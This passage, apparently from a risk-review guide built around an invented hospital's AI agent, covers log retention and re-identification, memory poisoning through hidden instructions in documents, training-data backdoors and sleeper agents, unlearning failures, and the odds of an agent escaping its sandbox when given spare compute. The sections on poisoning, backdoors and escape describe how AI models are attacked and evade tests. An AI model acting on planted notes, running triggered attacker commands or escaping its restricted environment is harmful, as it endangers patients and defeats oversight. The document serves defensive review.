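Listing the stores together also helps reviewers find dangerous combinations. CSB suggests that if West Fertilizer had studied its site layout because of the ammonia, it might have noticed how close the ammonia tanks were to the ammonium nitrate. At the hospital, someone who misused an administrator's account could set the spare agents to work on the conversation logs. If each agent read one conversation every ten seconds, 1,120 of them would get through all 36.5 million in under four days. A person reading at the same speed without a break would need more than 11 years. Reviewers who assessed the logs and the compute separately could easily miss this, because those assessing the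 logs might assume that nobody has time to read so much, and those assessing the compute might assume that the agents have nothing sensitive to read.

The form also gives specific teams something to do. The records office can propose a shorter retention period, and the IT department can find out which accounts open the backups. The security team can export a few thousand made-up conversations and see whether anyone gets an alert.

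## Records that become more harmful as they accumulate

Most of the 36.5 million conversations in the invented hospital's inventory are dull. A receptionist asks the agent to move an appointment, or a nurse asks it to shorten a letter. But the whole store can do far more harm than any one conversation could alone. Someone can identify a patient by combining facts from different conversations (linkage), and a single breach can expose everyone at once (concentration). The danger can also grow without any record changing, because later tools may extract things from old text that nobody could extract when the hospital saved it.

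### How harmless facts identify a patient

Suppose the hospital replaces every patient's name in the logs with a code. Under one code, one conversation includes the patient's date of birth, another their sex, and a third the district where they live.

Information theory uses bits to measure how much each fact reveals. One bit halves the number of candidates. Halving 2 million 21 times leaves about one, so it takes about 21 bits to single out one patient among 2 million.

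| Known fact | Possible values | Bits | Average number of patients who match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth (over 78 years) | 28,500 | 14.8 | 70 |
| Sex | 2 | 1 | 1 million |
| District | 64 | 6 | 31,250 |
| All three | 3.65 million | 21.8 | 0.55 |

On average, then, three ordinary facts are enough to single out a patient. This assumes that patients are spread evenly across birth dates, sexes and districts, and that the facts are independent, so that knowing a patient's district gives no clue to their age. Even then, some patients would share a combination by chance, and about 58% would have a unique one. If the thief also knew which of 20 equally busy clinics each patient attended, that share would rise to 97%.

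Real populations are less even. In a district full of students, many people were born in the same few years and are harder to tell apart, but a 97-year-old may stand out by year of birth alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an earlier study by Sweeney, which found that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. To name a patient, a thief would also need another list that pairs the same facts with names.

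The three facts may come from three separate conversations, so the retention period matters. For the next table, we assume that each conversation concerns one patient chosen at random.

| Retention | Conversations in store | Average per patient | Patients with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 million | 0.75 | 4% |
| 90 days | 4.5 million | 2.25 | 39% |
| 365 days | 18.25 million | 9.1 | 99% |
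| 730 days | 36.5 million | 18.25 | Nearly all |

Keeping conversations for 90 days instead of 30 triples the number stored, but the share of patients with three or more stored conversations rises almost tenfold. In practice, conversations would cluster around the sickest patients, who may also have the most to lose. This clustering would probably raise the 30-day share and lower the two-year share.

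### What language models can do with old text

Matching anonymous records to people used to require either structured data, such as film ratings, or hours of an investigator's time. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it from ordinary writing.

The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts and placed them in a pool of about 89,000 accounts. One model summarised each account, a search found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile, and two more models chose a match and rated their confidence in it.

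The method correctly matched 45.1% of people (its recall) when 99% of its guesses were right (its precision). (Another comparison in the paper, also with 89,000 candidates, gives a recall of 33%.) An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, reached 0.1% recall on the same accounts. Both methods used the same text, so the whole difference came from the tools.

In another experiment, an agent with web search tried to name 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts. It correctly identified 67% of them at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, trying to identify all 2 million of the hospital's patients would cost $2 million to $8 million, but a blackmailer interested in 1,000 of them would pay at most $4,000. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the agent mainly lowers the cost.

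In a third experiment, the researchers divided the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves, one from a general film forum and the other from several smaller ones, then tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This may be partly because people who discuss many films also write more revealing reviews, but the gap is large.

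The hospital shouldn't apply these percentages to its patients, because none of the experiments used hospital records. The Hacker News users were also probably easier to identify than most people, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had once linked their accounts to their real names. When the agent worked on 33 interviews with scientists whose names had been withheld, it appeared to identify nine and got two wrong, and the researchers could not fully verify the matches. One related study they cite found that commercial tools for removing personal details left enough in medical records and chatbot conversations to infer sensitive facts, but another found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

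A thief who copied the hospital's coded logs today and failed to decode them could try again with each new model. A review's finding that the logs are safe therefore applies only to the tools available at the time.

### One breach exposes everyone

In February 2026, Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* described a breach at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security researcher said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, but he analysed only a sample of a million messages, so the totals are his claim. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the company had misconfigured the app's platform, Google Firebase, and outsiders could easily register as users with access to the storage. The files included people's complete chat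 histories, some of them about suicide.

302.ai, another service that connects users to many models, left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could open. Most were images, video and audio, but Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that they also included more than 144,000 chat logs. Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of another company, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews, whose researchers found the files, has no evidence that criminals copied them. But TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* notes that the storage stayed open for about a month after the discovery in August 2026, and that nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open before then.

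Both companies were intermediaries, and a hospital could easily leave them out of its inventory by listing only itself and the model's developer. The mistakes were ordinary. Someone could just as easily have chosen the wrong setting for a store of 100 messages, but that would have harmed far fewer people.

Stored records can be exposed without a break-in. Business Standard's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises* describes how search engines listed conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared by public link. These reportedly included medical information and staff performance reviews. The sharing feature worked as designed, but many users probably expected that only the person they sent the link to would read the page.

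### When a court sets the retention period

An organisation may also lose control of its deletion schedule. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles to build ChatGPT. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang's *Order* (2025) in the case required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The software developer Simon Willison points out that this covered temporary chats and the output of paying business customers, which OpenAI had kept for only 30 days.

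OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it fair to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to save logs as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of the logs it had already saved, excluding those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to go on saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

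Other people then gained access to some of OpenAI's logs. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI had preserved. He relied on the reduced number, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts how the parties use the material, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). The re-identification experiments are a reason to trust the removal of details less, though the protective order should make an attack much less likely. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). As of early November, the court had still not ruled on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

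With logs kept for 30 days, the invented hospital would normally hold 1.5 million conversations. If a court gave it a similar order for 136 days, the length of OpenAI's general duty, it would save another 6.8 million that it had meant to delete. The total would reach 8.3 million, and under similar terms those conversations would remain in storage after the order ended. The hospital can't prevent this, but it can decide in advance where to put the extra logs and who could open them.

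### Why scoring one conversation at a time misses this

Suppose the hospital's reviewers read 500 conversations and score each from 1 to 10 for the harm it would cause if it leaked, and the average is 1.4. They would expect about the same average whether the store held 500 conversations or 36.5 million, and it wouldn't change when a better model came out.

Multiplying the average by the number of conversations would partly account for concentration but would still miss linkage. The conversations with the date of birth, the sex and the district could each score 1, and a filter that looks for names would pass all three. The harm comes from combining them, and the score sheet doesn't rate the combination.

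A better test is to take everything stored under, say, 200 patient codes and have a tester try to identify the patients, using a current model inside the hospital's own systems. The reviewers can record how many patients the tester identified correctly, how many guesses were wrong and what the attempt cost. They should repeat the test when the retention period gets longer or a much more capable model appears.

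### The case for keeping logs

Security teams also link conversations to catch misuse. A clerk looking up one patient is probably routine, but if the same clerk looks up 40 people on one street, somebody should ask why. Without logs, the team would have no earlier requests to compare each new one with.

From June 2026, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to let it keep their conversations for at least 30 days because, as its *Covered Models* explains, some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described the same problem but proposed a system that looks for patterns across interactions while OpenAI keeps none of the customer's text. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only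 a narrowly defined safety signal. It was still being tested with early customers, so there is little evidence yet of how much misuse it would miss. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its requirement less than three months after introducing it, following complaints from business customers. The reversal suggests that retention had a commercial cost, but it doesn't settle whether 30 days of logs made the models safer.

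Investigators often need records that are months old. Anthropic found its models' April break-in only in July, when it searched old test runs. It could not have found the break-in this way if it had deleted those runs after 30 days.

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, also depend on old conversations. OpenAI closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 for violent content but did not tell the police, because it judged that the material did not show an imminent and credible risk. The attacker killed eight people the following February. Without the logs, people outside OpenAI would find it very hard to examine that judgement or ChatGPT's responses. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in December a judge ordered most of the conversations into the public court record, over OpenAI's objection. Anyone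 who keeps logs for accountability is likely to lose some control over who reads them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Linkage | One large breach | Later tools | Cost to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Leaves fewer facts about each patient | Limits how much a thief can take | Leaves less old text to analyse | They lose older conversations |
| Separate stores | Helps until someone joins them | Reduces the worst case | Helps little once a thief has the text | Searches take longer |
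| Encryption | No help once someone has decrypted the text | Strong if the thief has no key | Helps until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption | Small if they can get the key |
| Deleting selected conversations | Removes the most revealing facts | Removes the most harmful contents | Works only on conversations nobody has copied | They may lose the evidence they need |

Short retention is the only one of these measures that substantially reduces all three dangers without anyone having to judge which conversations are sensitive. It also hinders investigators the most.

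Separating the records into several databases does not necessarily reduce the expected loss. If each database has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, a hospital with one database has a 1% chance of losing all 36.5 million conversations. If the hospital splits them equally among ten databases, each behind a separate account, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach rises to 9.6%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the conversations. The expected loss is 365,000 conversations a year in both cases, although losing everything at once becomes extremely unlikely with ten databases.

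The hospital could also give each patient a new code every month, so that a thief couldn't link a patient's conversations just by sorting them by code. Language models weaken this protection. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two periods separated by a year, and used language models to match about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. The hospital has much less text about most patients than those users had written, so changing the codes would still help.

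TechRadar describes the chat logs at 302.ai as unencrypted. Encryption would have protected them if the key had been stored elsewhere. It does not protect records from a staff member with too much access, or from a court that orders the hospital to decrypt them. When the hospital deletes records, it also has to make sure the backups and the supplier's copies are deleted. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an AI system's stored memory when it is no longer needed, but the hospital has to decide when that is.

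A reasonable compromise is for the hospital to keep the full text of conversations for 30 days, and to keep those that staff mark for longer retention in a separate encrypted store. It would also keep a short event record of each conversation for 730 days, with the time, the staff account, the patient number and the tools the agent used. From the event records, investigators could see that a clerk had opened 40 records for patients on one street, but not what the clerk had asked. The event record is still sensitive because it could reveal who attends a psychiatric clinic, so only the security team should be able to search it.

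The 30-day limit depends on how quickly the hospital notices problems. If the hospital typically discovers misuse after six weeks, it may have to accept a 90-day limit and the much higher risk of linkage. If the security team can cut that to two weeks, 30 days should usually be enough. Faster detection would therefore also reduce how much a thief could take.

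## Memory, training data and model weights that change behaviour later

The agent's own notes can harm patients even if no person reads them, unlike a stolen conversation log, because the agent acts on what it finds in the notes. Training data and model weights also hold material that can change a system's behaviour long after someone put it there. Reviewers can easily miss these hazards if they test the agent in separate conversations.

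### Notes that the agent reads in a later session

The HAZOP of the invented hospital's memory service found that most faults in its 150,000 notes cause harm only later. The release mechanism is retrieval, which happens when the agent searches its memory in another session and adds a faulty note to the text it is working from. The hospital deletes notes after 30 days, so a false note could first cause harm up to a month after it was stored, or years after in a system without deletion.

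*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the process in two equations:

M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the memory after session t, τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of that session, and U is whatever process updates the memory afterwards. At the start of a session with task x<sub>t</sub>, the search ρ selects c<sub>t</sub>, the notes that the agent will see. The memory starts empty. A false note written after session 1 is stored in M<sub>1</sub>, and the agent can first read it in session 2. A tester who clears the memory before each test always starts with an empty memory, as in session 1, and so never sees the note's effect.

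An attacker doesn't need access to the memory service. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then had six recent models process them. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save a false memory about its user. In separate tests, the researchers put false memories among genuine ones, opened new conversations without the original document, and checked whether the assistant retrieved the false memory and acted on it. The table gives the ranges across the six models. For the first row, each model decided for itself what to save. For the retrieval rates and the whole attack, a separate model chose which saved memories to retrieve:

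| Stage | False preferences and beliefs | False instructions about actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A related request retrieves it | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| An unrelated request retrieves it | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| The model acts on it after a related request retrieves it | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| The whole attack works, with a related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
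| The whole attack works, with an unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model and saved only 6.5% of the false instructions about actions. But when such an instruction was already in its memory and a related request retrieved it, the model still acted on it 60% of the time. Its main protection was therefore that it rarely saved these instructions. The results also depended on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 saved almost every false preference in its own provider's set-up and fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The hospital would therefore learn little about its own memory service from a supplier's test of the model alone.

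The rows for unrelated requests show how a test across sessions can still miss a stored note. If a tester plants a note and follows it with ten unrelated requests, each with a 5% chance of retrieving it, there is a 60% chance that none of them will. So the follow-up requests have to be about the same subject as the note.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a case closer to the hospital's. Their agents answered questions about health records and used one memory for all staff. The attack was meant to make the agent confuse one patient's number with another's. When the memory was empty, it worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the memory already held six ordinary entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

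This result is encouraging for a hospital with 150,000 notes, but the test used one pair of patients, and the result probably depends on how the agent searches. Sunil and colleagues' agent retrieved the three entries whose wording was closest to the question, so genuine entries about the patient could displace the false one. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the false memories were also stored among genuine ones, but related requests still retrieved at least 90% of the false ones. A false note on a subject that no genuine note covers would be more likely to be retrieved.

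Other design choices affect the risk. *MemPoison* (2026) measured corruption rates of 55 to 67% in ten agents without defences. The rates were higher when the false material came from a tool or another agent than when a user typed it, and higher in memories that stored text intact than in those that broke it into separate facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found the agent Hermes much more vulnerable than another agent, OpenClaw, partly because Hermes copies its saved memory into its instructions at the start of every session, whether or not the memory is relevant.

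A retrieval store, a collection of documents that an agent searches for useful passages, has the same weakness. It may be worse at the hospital, where notes expire after 30 days but a referral letter can stay in a patient's record for decades.

### One false note at the hospital

Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text that leads the agent to save a false note saying a certain clinic has stopped taking urgent referrals. The hospital's notes should be about individual patients, but this one reads like a general rule, so the agent retrieves it for many patients. If it comes up in 0.1% of the 50,000 daily conversations, it affects 50 a day, or 4,500 if staff take 90 days to find it. If the agent acted on it in 60% of those conversations, the lowest rate for actions in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests with related requests, it would make 2,700 wrong referral decisions.

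The 30-day limit should cap the total at 1,500 conversations. But an agent that reads the note on day 29 may repeat its contents in a new note, which then lasts another 30 days. To prevent this, the hospital could store the original source's date with each note and count the 30 days from then.

A random weekly sample of 500 notes would have only about a 0.3% chance of including the false note, so the hospital should also sort the notes by how often the agent retrieves them. A normal note about one patient is unlikely to come up 50 times a day, so the false one would probably be near the top.

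### Checks when the agent writes, stores and retrieves

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects the memory of its Microsoft 365 assistant. Before the assistant saves anything, classifiers look for malicious instructions and remove them. Another check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user appears to want. Stored memories are subject to the same encryption and compliance rules as other mailbox data. An audit log records every update, so investigators can see when a memory changed.

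Microsoft's account gives less detail about retrieval. One of its principles is to recheck a memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before use, but it doesn't describe such a check among the product's current features. Microsoft's separate guidance for developers gives an example of a filter that screens memories before they reach the agent. Neither document includes a measured success rate, so they are more useful for deciding where to put checks than for showing that the checks work.

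Telling the model to be careful is not enough. Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions not to save memories from outside documents, and used an automated method to improve the wording. This reduced the rate for false preferences to 6.2% on Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, but the rate rose to 64.6% when they adapted the attack to the new instructions. The same defence kept Claude and Gemini at zero, so a hospital that changed models could lose its protection even if its instructions stayed the same.

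Microsoft recommends enforcing the limits on memory outside the model. The invented hospital already limits notes to information from the patient's record or from staff, but referral letters are part of that record. The hospital should tighten the rule so that the memory service rejects any note whose only source is a document from outside the hospital. The agent would lose some useful reminders, but it could read the letter again.

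### Documents that plant a behaviour during training

The supplier, not the hospital, holds the training data. An attacker who gets documents into it can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor doesn't lapse with time, and deleting the documents after training doesn't remove it, because the model has already learned from them. Testing won't reveal it unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

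*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a behaviour in a large model as in a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as models grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant this behaviour, but 100 were not.

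For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (pieces of words). An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, would have needed 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

People who quote the number 250 often leave out the study's limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a planted tendency to switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and that the study's models were much smaller than today's most advanced ones.

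*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) filled part of this gap. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data of which 0.1% was planted. The planted data was intended to make the models issue a command chosen by the attacker when they read a trigger. The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place somewhere the agent would read it, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%.

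The behaviour barely showed in the raw models, so a supplier that tested only those would probably have missed it. It emerged during the first stage of clean training, when the models learned the format of a conversation. Ordinary tests of the finished agents would not have revealed it either, because the agents did about as well as unpoisoned ones and, without the trigger, issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

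Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's commands. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of their data was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. But the attack worked better as the models grew, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published a full test on a model the size of commercial models.

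A hospital can't inspect billions of documents, but it can limit what a planted behaviour could do. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, giving it as few permissions as possible, and checking risky commands before they run. The invented hospital would benefit most from letting the code-running tool reach only a short list of approved addresses. This would help whatever the trigger was, and also if a false note in memory caused the same command.

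### Looking for planted behaviours

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in a paper on "sleeper agents" that a planted behaviour could survive safety training. Their models were helpful in tests but switched to harmful behaviour in response to a cue such as the current year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes such models as dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations and the cue can look harmless. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours themselves, so their work is evidence that a backdoor can persist, not that commercial models contain one.

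Since then, researchers have begun to find traces of a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious inputs. None of them triggered the behaviour, but they were close enough to the real trigger to suggest where to search for it. On another model, whose trigger was a passage from Shakespeare, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character.

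This is progress, but the researchers already knew the answers. Someone examining a commercial model would have a list of odd phrases and could not tell at a glance which one was a near miss. An empty list would not prove that the model was clean. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so the hospital could only ask its supplier to run it and report the results.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

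A filter might find something in planted documents, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it produce unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers and ask about its favourite animal. In a test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before this training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait chose cats in 2.9%.

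Reviewers have reason to worry when a supplier trains a new model on an older model's output. If the older model had a harmful trait, the new one might acquire it even if the supplier removed every harmful sentence from that output. The supplier might not notice the trait until a user raised the relevant subject.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small addition to the weights, and only when that addition was neither too small nor too large. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a student model's answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when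 the researchers left them out. The rate before training was 8.9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method, which gives the teacher a trait through its instructions, worked clearly on only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex opinion.

But calling the effect an "artifact" may be too dismissive. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 using numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, reports that a preference for tigers passed to a version of Llama 3.1 through ordinary text that the teacher had paraphrased. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in a small raw model, with widely varying results. The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same original model, as they often do when a company trains a new version on an old version's output. A reviewer should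 therefore ask the supplier which models produced its training data, but should rank this risk below poisoned memory, because memory attacks have already worked on commercial assistants.

### A model that refuses and a model that doesn't know

A model's weights hold knowledge as well as behaviours. If a model declines a request for help with a biological weapon, its weights may or may not contain the information. A test of single questions gives the same result in both cases. The difference appears when someone finds a wording that gets past the refusal, or when further training removes the refusal.

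Some developers try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning, but most methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports an attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly removed knowledge through prompts alone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which retraining restored more than 88%, and notes that training on harmless, unrelated material can also undo the removal. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 training steps restored nearly all of the lost performance on a test of hazardous biology, and that no method tested was robust.

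*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for its own method, which kept accuracy on the removed material below 40% after five rounds of retraining. Guessing would score about 35%, and most other methods passed 45% after one round. The method still needs testing by other researchers and against longer retraining.

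Keeping the material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents related to biological threats. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents. A gentler version, used for the last stage of training, passed these documents to a classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biological text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back.

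These models were small, and the researchers used multiple-choice and similar questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

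A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. If the invented hospital connected a filtered model to a library of medical papers, its reviewers would have to assess the library too.

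The evidence is thinner for models that work with DNA or proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Nobody had tested how well this kind of model resists retraining. The paper also describes an alternative in which developers confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights and remove that part before release, but can keep a complete version for trusted users.

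### Why nobody can recall released weights

While a supplier keeps the weights on its own computers, it can correct some mistakes by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that a supplier could also remove hazardous knowledge again, with little computation, each time it retrains the model.

These options disappear once someone else has the file. Anyone with a copy can run it without the supplier's filters or logs and retrain it in private. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that after a public release there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Theft has the same result, except that the supplier may not know it has happened. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model take up 13.8 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in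 under two minutes over a one-gigabit connection.

The model's knowledge can therefore become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to extract it or connect the model to new tools. A supplier deciding whether to publish weights should test the model both in its normal form and after retraining it as an attacker would. Open weights let outside researchers study the model and let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers. But publishing them still requires more evidence than launching a hosted service, because the supplier can't reverse it.

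### Questions for each store

The questions below draw on Microsoft's guidance, which recommends recording the source, identity, time and model version for every memory, and testing for attacks that unfold over several sessions. The hospital can itself answer the questions about memory, but it has to ask the supplier about training data and weights.

| Subject | Agent memory and retrieval stores | Training data | Model weights |
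|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Can we trace each note to a person or document, and to the model version that wrote it? | Which sources did the supplier use, and which models generated any of the text? | Is this the version we reviewed, and who has retrained it since? |
| Write access | Can an outside document, a tool or another agent cause a note? Who else will read it? | Who can add material, including contractors and the public? | Who can change or copy the weights? |
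| Expiry | When does a note expire, and can the agent renew it by copying it? | If the supplier finds a bad document, will it retrain the models that learned from it? | Can the supplier withdraw every copy? If not, what did it test before release? |
| Tests across sessions | If we plant a harmless false note, does a related request from another account bring it up days later? Does it disappear after deletion? | Did the supplier look for hidden triggers after the final stage of training as well as before? | Does removed knowledge return after retraining, or when a search tool supplies part of it? |

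For the memory test, the hospital could put a made-up clinic opening time in a dummy referral letter and have the agent summarise it. Two days later, a tester on a different account would ask when the clinic opens. The team would then delete the note, ask again, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. If the supplier won't answer a question about its data or weights, the reviewers should enter "unknown" in the hazard log and name someone to pursue it.

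## Reserves of compute and capabilities the tests did not reach

What a model can do in a test depends partly on how much computing power the testers give it. The invented hospital's reviewers might set the agent a task twenty times and stop each run after an hour. But 1,120 of the hospital's 1,600 agent places are idle in normal use, and anyone who can start agents could fill all the idle places with agents working on the same task overnight.

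### How people can use spare compute

With spare compute, one agent can work for longer, or many agents can attempt the same task or divide a large job. Spare compute may also be usable for training, because many of the chips (GPUs) that run models can also train them. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which an AI agent can order training runs, then use and test the resulting model. With $500 of these services for each test, Anthropic's Opus 5 raised another model's score on a set of software repairs from about 18% to 50%. Opus 5 could change the training data, the training settings and the software around the model. A review of the original model would have given little information about the new one.

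*Athanor* (2026) describes a similar project that cost about $11,800. The agents had 3,315 GPU-hours and used 54% of them for training, 22% for evaluation and 17% for generating text, nearly all of it as training material. A hundred GPUs could supply that many hours in a day and a half. The hospital's inventory should therefore record whether its reserved compute can train models, because someone could use such compute to retrain a downloaded model with public weights.

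### Twenty tests and 1,120 attempts

Suppose an agent has probability p of escaping its restricted environment on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The middle column of the table uses p = 0.002, or one success in 500 attempts on average.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if independent | Chance if success depends on a faulty setting |
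|---|---|---|
| 20 (the review's tests) | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 480 (agents in normal use) | 62% | 2% |
| 1,120 (idle places) | 89% | 2% |
| 1,600 (all places) | 96% | 2% |

Twenty failures in twenty runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 14%, though the reviewers would probably conclude from them that the agent can't get out. If the success rate is 0.2%, they would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

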